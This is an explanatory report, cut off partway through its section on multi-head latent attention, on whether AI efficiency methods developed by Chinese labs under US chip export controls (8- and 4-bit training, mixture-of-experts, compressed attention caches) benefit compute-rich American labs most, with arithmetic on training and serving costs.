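# Compute-rich AI labs and the efficiency methods developed under chip restrictions

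## What is the claim, and who are the labs with and without chips?

Large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots and coding assistants, take many specialised chips to build and run. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of the best of these chips to China. Meanwhile, Chinese developers, the best known being DeepSeek, have published methods that reduce the computation a model needs. The main methods store numbers less precisely, use only part of the model for each piece of text, and compress what the model keeps in memory about the text so far.

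Several analysts argue that efficiency methods developed under chip restrictions help American companies most, because those companies can buy all the chips they can pay for. In its strong form, the claim is that these methods raise the capability of labs with many chips more than that of the labs that developed them out of scarcity, because the former apply them to more hardware. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz made this case early in 2025 in Just Security's *What DeepSeek Really Changes About AI Competition*. They reasoned that a method that lets a small lab reproduce an existing model cheaply also lets OpenAI, Google or Anthropic build a much stronger one on the tens of thousands of chips each already has. They call this the performance effect. Its counterpart, the access effect, is that cheaper methods let more developers reach a given capability.

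In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that he expected both American and Chinese labs to use DeepSeek's methods in training runs that cost billions of dollars, and to get better models for the same money. Amodei has a stake in this argument, since he runs one of the labs with the most chips and wrote the essay to defend the export rules.

The claim could be wrong for several reasons. Something other than scarcity may have produced the methods, or the well-supplied labs may not use them or may have had equivalents of their own. The methods may also help every lab in the same proportion, in which case a tenfold gap in hardware stays a tenfold gap, as Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out. For example, if one lab has ten units of hardware and another has one, a method that doubles what each unit achieves gives them the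 equivalent of twenty units and two. The difference between them grows from nine units to eighteen while the ratio stays ten to one, so whether the larger lab gained "more" depends on how capability grows with computation.

Commentators often confuse this claim with another, that cheaper AI raises the world's total demand for computing. That argument became prominent in January 2025, when shares in Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, fell about 17% because investors expected demand to fall. Either claim could be true without the other. Total demand could rise without benefiting the leading labs if cheap models won millions of new users for small providers. The leading labs could also extend their lead without ordering more chips, by using every saving to build better models on the hardware they already had. Amodei touches on both claims in his essay, where he argues that efficiency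 gains make companies spend more on training because a more capable model is worth so much to them. But this describes only one kind of firm's budget, so it doesn't establish who gains most from a method or whether total demand rises.

### Training, running and the compute multiplier

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. The numbers inside the function are its parameters, and a large model has hundreds of billions. During training, a computer compares the model's predictions with trillions of tokens of real text and repeatedly adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems in mathematics or programming, and the computer adjusts the parameters to make whatever led to correct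 answers more likely. Running the finished model is called inference. The model produces one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation for the next.

Almost all current language models are transformers, a design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer is a stack of layers, each with two main components. The first, attention, lets each token use information from the tokens before it, with more weight on the relevant ones, so that a pronoun can take in information from the name it stands for. The second, the feed-forward network, then processes each token separately. Attention requires much more computation in long texts because it compares each token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the number of comparisons.

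AI computation is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. As a rule of thumb, running a model takes two operations per token for each parameter in use, and training takes six, because working out the adjustments takes about twice as much arithmetic as making the prediction. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek-R1, the model that drew the world's attention in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Its estimate for o1, the OpenAI model that R1 resembled, is ten times higher, though Epoch AI calls that figure speculative. "Compute" usually refers to both this arithmetic and the hardware that performs it. Chips are also limited by the time they spend waiting for data from memory or other chips, and several of the Chinese methods reduce this waiting as well as the arithmetic.

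A method's value is its compute multiplier, the factor by which it cuts the compute needed to reach a given performance. (Research papers call this the compute-equivalent gain.) In Amodei's example, a method with a multiplier of 2 cuts the cost of one score on coding tasks from $10 million to $5 million, and the cost of a higher score from $100 million to $50 million. The example assumes that the method works equally well at every budget, which is not true of every method. He reports that every leading lab regularly finds small multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes one of about 2, and once in a while one near 10. Multipliers compound, so three independent gains of 1.2 combine to about 1.7. Effective compute is physical compute times the multiplier of the methods in use, so a $10 million training run with a 2x method is equivalent to a $20 million run without it.

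A multiplier of 2 equals only six to eight months of normal progress, because the whole field improves quickly. The Just Security article estimates that algorithmic progress normally halves training cost every eight months, a factor of about 2.8 a year, and Amodei guesses a factor of 4. Both sources therefore judge DeepSeek-V3, the December 2024 model on which DeepSeek built R1, to be roughly on the existing trend. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025), a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, reaches the same conclusion and describes the advance itself as less surprising than the fact that it came from a Chinese lab.

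### The chip restrictions

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control office of the US Commerce Department, issued the first broad rule on 7 October 2022. According to Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022), BIS had sent notices to the chip designers Nvidia and AMD in late August. The rule set thresholds for a chip's processing power and the speed of its connections to other chips, which shut Nvidia's A100 and forthcoming H100 out of China.

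Nvidia soon had legal substitutes. According to CSIS, the company blew fuses on finished A100s to slow their connections while leaving their processing power intact, and sold them as A800s. The H800, a version of the H100, required minor re-engineering. Both chips fell below the threshold for connection speed, and both were so close to the originals that Chinese buyers had little reason to smuggle the restricted versions. Former officials told CSIS that the administration understood the problem by December 2022, but BIS did not tighten the thresholds to block the two chips until October 2023. DeepSeek reports that it trained V3 on H800s, so it had nearly full arithmetic power but slow connections between chips.

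After the 2023 rule, Nvidia sold China the H20, which is weaker for training but comparatively good at running models. Exporting it was still legal in January 2025, when Amodei called for a ban. By October 2025 it needed an export licence, and IFP's *Assessing the impacts of exporting the NVIDIA B30A AI chip* (2025) noted that the US government had approved only limited quantities. The debate then turned to the much stronger H200. CFR's *China’s AI Chip Deficit* warned that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than its own factories could supply before 2028 or 2029.

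In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration also issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a licensing system for advanced chips that covered every country. In May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Over the next year and a half, it did not enforce, repeal or fully replace the rule.

These measures all controlled where chips could go, but a Chinese company could still rent time on chips in another country. The newest rule, which BIS announced on 15 November 2026 and which took effect on 19 November, addresses such rentals. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go into a data centre that supplies "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Data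 centres that already supply such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also extends licensing to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned buyers, and formally removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100 scores a little under 16,000, so the limit is equivalent to about 760 H100s, counted across all linked sites. DeepSeek reports that V3's final training run took 2.788 million chip-hours, which would be about five months on 760 chips of that class. The limit therefore allows a slow repeat of a 2024 model's training run but leaves very little room for a run on the scale of 2026.

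### The size of the gap

In this report, a compute-rich lab has hardware on the scale of the leading developers, and a compute-poor lab has roughly a tenth of that or less. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and OpenAI spent even more.

Comparing individual data centres gives a similar result. Huawei, China's largest designer of AI chips, runs one of the country's biggest AI data centres at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated its size from satellite photographs. They worked out the site's power capacity from the cooling equipment on and around the buildings, then used Huawei's chip sales to judge which chips are installed there. They estimated that the site has the computing capacity of 81,000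 H100s, about 7% of that of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. The estimate ranges from 36,000 to 141,000, and even the top of that range is only about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100 equivalents in early 2028.

The ratio is smaller for the two countries as a whole. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (2026), puts US compute capacity at roughly seven times China's. The ratio is larger for chip production. Somala and Bye, in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (2026), put Huawei's output of computing power at about a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. These two ratios measure different things, since Nvidia sells to the whole world and Huawei is not China's only source of chips. Still, the larger shortfall in production suggests that the gap in installed capacity will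 widen unless Chinese companies can import or rent chips.

Limited money also contributes to the shortage. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* compares Alibaba's plan to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years with the $650 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend in 2026 alone. That is about $18 billion a year for Alibaba, one of China's richest AI developers, and an average of more than $160 billion for each American company. Export rules cannot explain all of that difference. In written testimony to a House committee, Kyle Chan named limited capital alongside the chip controls as a reason Chinese labs, especially start-ups, are short of compute.

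DeepSeek fits the label of a chip-poor lab less well than its reputation suggests, at least for the period that made it famous. Its paper on V3 gives a cost of $5.6 million, which covers the chip-hours of the final training run at $2 each but excludes experiments, salaries and the purchase of the hardware. CSIS cites an estimate by the consultancy SemiAnalysis, based on anonymous sources, that DeepSeek and its parent company had about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation: 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s and 30,000 H20s. Amodei guessed that, if that is right, DeepSeek's chip count was within a factor of two or three of those of the major American labs. He concluded that the export rules were not the main reason for its inventiveness, and he expected the gap in chips to grow with the next generation of data centres.

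### Who publishes and who does not

The main Chinese publishers of efficiency methods are DeepSeek, Moonshot (which makes the Kimi models) and Alibaba (which makes Qwen). They have released the weights (trained parameters) of many of their models for anyone to download and run, along with technical reports on how they built them. The compute-rich labs are mainly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, though Meta and SpaceX also own hardware on that scale. Lawfare noted in early 2025 that the American frontier labs, except Meta, had largely stopped publishing in detail.

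The division is not fixed. Epoch AI noted in April 2026 that Alibaba was leaning towards closed releases and that Meta, once the chief American advocate of open models, was reportedly planning to keep its next model closed, at least at first.

Any competitor can use published methods, whereas a Chinese lab has to infer most of what OpenAI or Anthropic does from hints, departing staff and the behaviour of their models. Secrecy also makes it hard to tell how much the compute-rich labs have gained from published methods. CSIS found that American companies were already adapting DeepSeek's techniques in early 2025, but had also discovered some of them independently without disclosing it.

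## How do low-precision training and mixture-of-experts cut the cost of training?

Training a language model consists mostly of multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Low-precision training speeds up each multiplication, and the mixture-of-experts (MoE) design reduces the number of multiplications. DeepSeek-V3 uses both, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes them in enough detail for a competitor to copy them.

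### What shorter numbers save, and what they spoil

Chips store a model's numbers in floating-point form, a binary version of scientific notation. One bit holds the sign, the exponent bits hold the order of magnitude, and the mantissa bits hold the significant digits. More exponent bits widen the range of numbers a format can represent, and more mantissa bits narrow the gaps between them. BF16, long the usual training format, has 8 exponent bits and 7 mantissa bits. E4M3, the version of FP8 that DeepSeek chose, has 4 exponent bits and 3 mantissa bits. Its largest value is 448, its smallest positive value is about 0.002, and it cannot represent any number between 1 and 1.125.

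Halving the length of each number halves the data that a chip has to fetch from memory, so the chip is idle less. It also shrinks the circuit that multiplies two numbers, so designers can fit more multipliers on a chip. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, multiply 8-bit matrices twice as fast as BF16 ones. Nvidia's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) reports speedups over BF16 of four times on the GB200 and six times on the GB300 for 4-bit matrices. A whole training run speeds up by less because matrix multiplication is only part of the work. If it takes 70% of the time, doubling its speed makes the run take 65% as long, a speedup of about 1.5 times.

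Converting everything to FP8 without precautions damages training. For each parameter, the computer calculates a gradient, a number that gives the direction and size of the next adjustment. Many gradients are tiny, and E4M3 rounds anything below about 0.001 to zero, an error called underflow. Software usually counters this by multiplying a whole matrix by one number, called a scaling factor, so that the largest entry just fits the format. It reverses the scaling after the matrix multiplication. But a single unusually large entry, an outlier, then sets the scale for all the others, and small entries can still round to zero.

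A 4-bit format shows the damage most simply, because the common one can store only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, with either sign. Suppose that eight numbers, one of them 60, have to fit into it, in two tiles of four:

| | First tile | Second tile |
|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 0.3, −0.6, 0.9, 1.2 | 0.6, −0.3, 1.2, 60 |
| After rounding with one shared scale | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 60 |
| After rounding with one scale per tile | 0.3, −0.6, 0.8, 1.2 | 0, 0, 0, 60 |

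With a shared scale, software divides every number by 10 so that 60 becomes 6. The number 1.2 becomes 0.12, which is closer to 0 than to 0.5, so it rounds to 0, as do the other six ordinary numbers. With its own scale, the first tile only needs dividing by 0.2, which gives 1.5, −3, 4.5 and 6. Only 4.5 isn't an available value, so it rounds to 4 and becomes 0.8 instead of 0.9 when scaled back. The outlier's three neighbours still round to 0, but the outlier no longer affects the other tile. FP8 has a wider range, so it takes a far larger outlier to make ordinary numbers round to 0 in the same way.

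Errors also build up during addition. Each entry in the product of two matrices is a sum of thousands of products, and the H800's matrix units keep only about 14 bits of the running total when they work in FP8. Once the total is large, small additions are lost, just as 1,000 plus 0.3 is still 1,000 if you can keep only four digits. When DeepSeek tested sums of 4,096 products, the largest error was nearly 2%.

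### DeepSeek's 8-bit recipe

DeepSeek gave small pieces of each matrix their own scaling factors. It used one factor for every 128 numbers in a token's vector of activations, the intermediate results that pass from layer to layer, and one for every 128-by-128 block of weights. To keep long sums precise, the chip moved its running total into a 32-bit register after every 128 products and applied the scaling factors there.

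Some parts of the model stay in BF16 or 32-bit form because they are sensitive to error or take little time. These are the layers that turn tokens into vectors and back, the normalisation steps, attention, and the router that assigns tokens to experts. The optimiser, which adjusts the weights, keeps a 32-bit master copy of each one because one adjustment is often too small to change an 8-bit number.

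Developers judge a low-precision recipe by its effect on the loss, the model's average prediction error. In *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), DeepSeek reports that the losses from FP8 and BF16 training differed by less than 0.25% in tests on models with 16 billion and 230 billion parameters. The V3 report describes this difference as within the random variation between training runs. DeepSeek did not train a BF16 version of V3 for comparison, which would have cost more than V3 itself, so the gap at V3's full size and training length is an extrapolation.

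*To FP8 and Back Again* (2024), a study of training stability, infers from DeepSeek's recipe that earlier FP8 schemes did not work well enough to save money. Those schemes had at best one scaling factor per row, and the study argues that DeepSeek would not have had to write its own low-level code if they had been stable. It also calls for rigorous tests of whether any new scheme matches BF16, because a recipe may suit only the architecture and settings it was tuned on. The fine scaling also slows computation on the H800, where moving partial sums out of the matrix units and rescaling them takes considerable time. DeepSeek asked chip makers to build the scaling into the hardware, and Blackwell chips include it.

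### From 8 bits to 4

Two 4-bit formats are in use for training. MXFP4, an industry standard, gives each block of 32 numbers one scaling factor, which must be a power of two. Nvidia's NVFP4 uses blocks of 16, with a more precise 8-bit factor for each block and another factor for the whole matrix. The power-of-two rule can leave some of MXFP4's few available values unused. If a block needs dividing by 1.1, software has to divide it by 2, so the largest number ends up near 3 and the values 4 and 6 go unused. Nvidia trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens in each format. The loss was about 2.5% worse than BF16 with MXFP4 and 1.5% worse with NVFP4, and MXFP4 needed 36% more tokens to match NVFP4's loss. Nvidia has an interest in its own format's success, but the result fits the difference in design.

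Nvidia's recipe also limits rounding error in several ways. About 15% of the layers, mostly the last ones, stay in BF16. Each 16-by-16 square of weights shares a scaling factor, because training reads each weight matrix by rows in one step and by columns in another, and row-shaped blocks would round the same weight in two different ways. The recipe rounds gradients stochastically, so 2.2 has an 80% chance of becoming 2 and a 20% chance of becoming 3. The errors then average out, whereas ordinary rounding would round 2.2 down every time. A Hadamard transform spreads outliers over their neighbours so that they don't force an extreme scale on the block. For example, a version for four numbers turns 8, 0, 0, 0 into 4, 4, 4, 4. Software transforms both matrices before multiplying them, and the two transforms cancel in the product.

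Nvidia used this recipe to train a 12-billion-parameter model that scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, against 62.62% for the same model trained in FP8. Its average on coding tests was about three points lower, which Nvidia suspects is noise. Nine months later, Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) described a 4-bit run on a far larger model. Between the two, *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) showed on a small model that an extra correction for outliers cuts the loss gap by over a third. Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) combined the best parts of several recipes in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) at the chip maker AMD used the other format, MXFP4, in *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4*.

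| Work | Format | Parameters | Training tokens | Loss gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* | NVFP4 | 12 billion | 10 trillion | Under 1% for most of the run, slightly above 1.5% at the end (against FP8) |
| *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics* | NVFP4 | 1.3 billion | 60 billion | 0.59% |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | NVFP4 | 550 billion, 55 billion active | 20 trillion | Under 0.4% on average (against short BF16 branches) |
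| Agrusa and colleagues | NVFP4 | 8 billion | 1 trillion | Under 1.2% |
| Agrusa and colleagues | NVFP4 | 30 billion, 3 billion active | 1 trillion | Under 0.81% |
| Wang and colleagues | MXFP4, simulated | 20 billion (MoE) | 2.1 billion | 0.2% |

The low figure for Nemotron 3 Ultra does not show how the model would have compared with one trained in BF16 for all 20 trillion tokens. Nvidia copied the model at three points in the run, switched the copies to BF16 and trained each on only another 74 billion tokens. The AMD figure comes from a very short run, and 4-bit training can fail late. When Agrusa and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with every layer in 4 bits, training collapsed only after 300 billion tokens. The ranking of their recipes did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and weaker recipes often looked better at first. Short trials can therefore rule out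 a bad recipe, but confirming a good one takes a long trial, which favours developers with enough hardware to run it.

Long low-precision runs have also had problems. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), Nvidia reports that 7% of the model's 120 billion parameters had a gradient of exactly zero by the end of training on 25 trillion tokens, and it attributes much of this to underflow. The Nemotron 3 Ultra run became unstable twice. Nvidia traced the first episode, at about 8 trillion tokens, to summing some gradients in BF16 instead of 32 bits to reduce communication. It never found the cause of the second, at about 16 trillion. Switching the whole model to BF16 did not help, which suggests that 4-bit arithmetic was not the cause, and Nvidia ended the run early, at 20 trillion tokens.

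Extra training tokens are easier to convert into money than a gap in loss. According to *Pretraining large language models with MXFP4 on Native FP4 Hardware* (2026), training in MXFP4 takes 8–9% more tokens than FP8 to reach the same quality. Suppose again that matrix multiplication takes 70% of the time and that 4-bit arithmetic doubles its speed. The run would be about 1.5 times as fast per token, and 9% more tokens would reduce the net gain to about 1.4. *Training LLMs with MXFP4* (2025) gives a similar figure, a theoretical speedup of more than 1.3 over FP8 for the backward pass, the part of training that computes gradients. Researchers do not yet agree on a recipe. Nvidia found stochastic rounding essential in its 12-billion-parameter model, but in the 2026 paper's tests on native hardware, full MXFP4 training with stochastic rounding failed to converge, and a fixed Hadamard transform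 restored stability.

The H800 and other chips of its generation have no circuits for 4-bit arithmetic, but they can store and send numbers in 4 bits. *Practical FP4 Training for Large-Scale MoE Models on Hopper GPUs* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this with activations while the chip calculates in FP8. DeepSeek took a related approach in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). In the later stages of training, software rounds the expert weights to 4 bits, then converts them back to FP8 for the arithmetic without further loss of precision. This adapts the model to 4-bit weights, which make it cheaper to run, but training needs as much arithmetic as before.

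### How a mixture-of-experts works

In an ordinary (dense) transformer, every token passes through the whole feed-forward network of each layer. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer has many smaller networks, called experts, and a router that assigns each token to a few of them. Most layers of DeepSeek-V3 have one shared expert that processes every token and 256 routed experts, of which each token uses 8.

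The router holds a learned vector *e* for each expert. It compares the token's vector *u* with each of them by multiplying the two entry by entry and adding up the results, then squeezes the sum into a score between 0 and 1:

*s*ᵢ = sigmoid(*u* · *e*ᵢ)

The layer selects the *k* experts with the highest scores (in V3, *k* is 8) and divides each of these scores by their sum to get weights that add up to 1. It then adds the weighted outputs of the selected experts to the output of the shared one. For example, if *k* is 2 and four experts score 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2, the token goes to the first two, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4.

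DeepSeek uses many small experts because they allow more combinations. There are about 400 trillion ways to choose 8 experts out of 256. If DeepSeek merged them into 32 experts, each eight times as large, and sent each token to one of them, the amount of computation per token would be the same, but there would be only 32 choices. The shared expert can learn what almost every token needs, such as basic grammar, so that the routed experts do not each have to learn it.

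Left alone, a router tends to favour a few experts, which then receive more training and become still more attractive. The older solution adds a penalty for uneven use to the loss. But the penalty also pulls the parameters away from their main purpose, predicting text. DeepSeek instead gives each expert a bias *b*, which it adds to the score only when selecting experts. After every training step, software updates the bias:

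*b*ᵢ ← *b*ᵢ + γ if expert *i* received fewer tokens than average 
*b*ᵢ ← *b*ᵢ − γ if it received more

In V3, γ was 0.001 for most of the run. If the second expert in the example stays overloaded and the third stays underused, their adjusted scores after 51 steps are 0.549 and 0.551, so the token goes to the third expert instead of the second. The weights still come from the original scores, 0.9 and 0.5, so the bias affects where a token goes but not how much each selected expert contributes.

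In DeepSeek's tests on models with 16 billion and 229 billion parameters, the bias method did better than the penalty on most benchmarks. This may be due more to looser balancing than to the absence of a penalty. The penalty in the comparison discouraged uneven use of experts within each text, whereas the bias evens out use over a whole batch of texts, so experts can specialise by subject. When DeepSeek applied a penalty over the whole batch, a small model reached a loss of 2.253, the same as with the bias, compared with 2.258 under the stricter penalty. V3 kept a very weak penalty to prevent extreme imbalance. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model that still uses the bias method, with separate biases for text and images because the two kinds of token tend to go to different experts.

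### The arithmetic of DeepSeek-V3's training run

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, but only 37 billion are active for any one token. At six operations per active parameter and token, the 14.8 trillion tokens of V3's main training stage required

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

This fits Epoch AI's slightly higher estimate for R1, which includes further training. The same rule gives much higher figures for dense models such as Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024 after training it on about 15.6 trillion tokens.

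| Model | Parameters active per token | Tokens | Training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Dense model of V3's total size | 671 billion | 14.8 trillion | 6.0 × 10²⁵ |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |

A dense model of V3's size would have needed 18 times as much arithmetic. But a compute multiplier compares models of equal performance, and a dense model that used all 671 billion parameters for every token would probably have been better than V3, so the MoE design's multiplier is probably lower than 18. The comparison with Llama is closer to what a multiplier measures. V3's base model beat Llama's on most of the benchmarks in DeepSeek's report with less than a tenth of the training FLOP. However, the two models also differed in their training data and in much else, so the MoE design accounts for only part of that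 factor.

DeepSeek has since made its models sparser. V4.1-Flash has 552 billion parameters in its main network and uses 16 billion of them for each token it writes. If training also used 16 billion parameters for each of the 45 trillion tokens, the run took about 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, only 30% more than V3 needed for a third as many tokens.

### What sparsity costs

An MoE model saves arithmetic but not memory, since every expert must stay in memory in case a token is routed to it. The routed experts account for about 654 billion of V3's 671 billion parameters. In FP8 the weights alone take up 671 gigabytes, more than the 640 gigabytes on a server with eight H800s. Training requires much more, because the master copy of the weights, the gradients and the optimiser's running averages add about 12 bytes per parameter. That comes to 8 terabytes, which would fill just over 100 H800s before the model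 processed any tokens. The same data for a dense model with 37 billion parameters would fit on six. Sparsity therefore reduces arithmetic much more than it reduces the number of chips a developer needs to start training.

When experts are spread over many chips, the chips have to send each token's vector to its experts and send the results back. DeepSeek found that this communication took about as long as the arithmetic, so its engineers had V3's chips do both at once. Otherwise, the chips would have been idle about half the time. The engineers also limited each token to experts on at most four servers. V3 sends vectors to the experts in FP8, which takes half as many bytes as BF16. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super and Ultra models reduce the traffic by using a small matrix to compress each token's vector to a quarter of its length before sending it. Nvidia uses the saving to give each token four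 times as many experts.

Uneven load wastes time because all the chips have to wait for the one with the busiest expert. In extreme cases, some experts receive almost no tokens and stop learning, so the developer pays for memory that contributes nothing. Even large developers have not fully solved this problem. During the Ultra run, imbalance stayed low in a typical layer. In the worst layer, however, Nvidia's measure of the busiest expert's load relative to an even share rose from 4.8 to about 12, out of a maximum of 23. Nvidia found that growing imbalance accompanied training instability but could not show that one caused the other.

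### Fewer operations or cheaper ones

The MoE design reduces the number of operations, while FP8 reduces the time and energy each operation takes. V3 would have needed the same 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations in BF16. Estimates of training FLOP therefore leave out the savings from low precision, while chip-hours include the savings from both methods. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* accounts for precision when it compares the compute needed to run DeepSeek's models, counting an FP8 operation as half a BF16 operation and an FP4 operation as a quarter.

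Mixture-of-experts reduces the number of operations and low precision speeds up each one, so their effects multiply. With under a tenth of Llama's operations, each at up to twice the speed, V3 could in principle have needed about a twentieth of the chip time. In practice, the chips ran far below their full speed. DeepSeek reports 2.664 million chip-hours for the main training stage, which works out at about 340 trillion operations per second for each chip, or roughly a sixth of what an H800 can do in FP8. The true figure is somewhat higher, since the rule of six operations leaves out the comparisons between tokens in attention, but the chips still spent much of their time on work outside the fast matrix units or waiting for data.

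How much money either method saves depends on the hardware. Low precision saves money only on chips with circuits for the format. Nvidia's older A100 has none for FP8, so DeepSeek's recipe would not speed up its arithmetic. An MoE model needs fewer operations on any chip, but training time falls proportionally only if the chips have enough memory to hold the experts and fast enough links to keep them supplied with tokens.

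## How does compressed attention cut the cost of running a model?

Low-precision arithmetic and mixture-of-experts make each token cheaper to process. Long texts raise the cost of running a model in a different way, because the model has to keep information about all the earlier text in memory and reread it for every new token. DeepSeek has repeatedly redesigned attention, the part of a transformer that draws on earlier tokens, to reduce this cost. Its first large model stored about 389,000 bytes per token, and its September 2026 model stores 890.

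### What the KV cache holds

The attention part of each layer consists of several heads that work in parallel. Each head multiplies a token's vector by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors: a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. It then compares the query of the current token *t* with the key of every token *s* up to that point. The results determine how much of each value goes into the output:

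output = Σₛ *a*ₛ *v*ₛ, with *a*ₛ = softmax(*q*ₜ · *k*ₛ / √*d*)

Here *d* is the length of a key, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Tokens whose keys closely match the query contribute most.

The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the text grows, so software stores them instead of calculating them again for each new token. This store is the KV cache. For each token it takes up

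2 × heads × numbers per head × layers × bytes per number,

where the 2 stands for one key and one value. DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers, each with 128 heads of 128 numbers. If it used ordinary multi-head attention and stored each number in BF16, which takes 2 bytes, a single token would need 2 × 128 × 128 × 61 × 2 bytes, or about 4 megabytes.

Few large models store a separate key and value for every head. A common alternative is grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one key and one value. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers with 8 shared key-value pairs in each, so a token takes 2 × 8 × 128 × 126 × 2 bytes, or 516 kilobytes. In multi-query attention, all the heads share one pair. *Hardware-Efficient Attention for Fast Decoding* (2025) explains that developers hesitate to go that far because quality suffers and because, when several chips divide the heads among themselves, each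 chip needs its own copy of the single pair, which cancels the memory saving. DeepSeek's method, multi-head latent attention (MLA), reduces V3's cache to 70 kilobytes per token.

These differences determine how many conversations a group of chips can hold in memory at once, and how long each can be. Suppose the chips have 500 gigabytes free after loading the model, and every user has a context of 128,000 tokens:

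| Design | Cache per token | Cache per user | Users in 500 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-head attention at V3's dimensions | 4.0 MB | 512 GB | 0 |
| Grouped-query attention in Llama 3.1 405B | 516 KB | 66 GB | 7 |
| MLA in DeepSeek-V3 | 70 KB | 9 GB | 55 |

Cache size also limits speed. A model first processes the input many tokens at a time (prefill), then writes the output one token at a time (decode). Prefill keeps a chip's arithmetic units busy because each weight fetched from memory is used for many tokens. In decode, the chip has to fetch the weights and the cache again for each new token. It can use each fetched weight for many users at once, but every user has a separate cache. With ordinary multi-head attention, the chip performs about one operation for each byte of cache it fetches, while an H800 could perform nearly 300 in the same time. The arithmetic units are therefore idle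 for most of the attention step, and a smaller cache reduces that idle time because it takes less time to fetch.

### Why agents make the cache the main cost

An AI agent, such as a coding assistant that runs programs and reads the results, works in many short rounds. In each round, the model receives the whole history again, with a little new text at the end. *DualPath* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that agent sessions on coding tasks averaged 157 rounds, with an average context of 32,700 tokens, of which only 429 were new in each round.

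If the server has kept the cache from the previous round, it only has to process the new tokens, and 98.7% of the context needs no further prefill. Without the cache, the server would process about 5.1 million input tokens in an average session, compared with about 67,000 when it reuses everything it can. American labs also charge less for cached input.

However, the server has to keep the cache somewhere while the agent's tools run. The chips' own memory can't hold the caches for every session, so operators move them to cheaper solid-state drives and load them back at the start of each round. Wu and colleagues, a team from DeepSeek and two Chinese universities, found that this loading had become the bottleneck, with chips idle while the data arrived. Newer hardware makes the problem worse, because data connections have not kept pace with computing speed. By their count, the speed of Nvidia's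 data connections relative to its chips' arithmetic fell by a factor of 14.4 between the Ampere generation, which includes the A100, and Blackwell. The team used idle network links on the decode machines to load caches by a second route, which raised throughput in live serving by an average factor of 1.96. A smaller cache eases the bottleneck without a second route, because there is less to load.

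Compressed attention also lowers the cost of training a model, especially an agent, because reinforcement learning involves running the model through the same long contexts.

### Multi-head latent attention

DeepSeek introduced MLA in DeepSeek-V2 in 2024. The method multiplies each token's vector *h* by a learned matrix to get a much shorter latent vector *c*, and two more matrices for each head *i* can turn *c* back into a key and a value:

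*c* = *W*ᴰ*h*  *k*ᵢ = *W*ᴷᵢ*c*  *v*ᵢ = *W*ⱽᵢ*c*

In V3, *h* has 7,168 numbers and *c* has 512. Only *c* goes into the cache. Training adjusts the three matrices along with the rest of the model, so the compression adapts to keep the information the heads use. Unlike in multi-query attention, each head still has its own keys and values, though all are computed from the same 512 numbers.

It would be wasteful to decompress the keys of every earlier token each time the model writes a new one. MLA avoids this by regrouping the multiplication:

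*q* · (*W*ᴷ*c*) = ((*W*ᴷ)ᵀ*q*) · *c*

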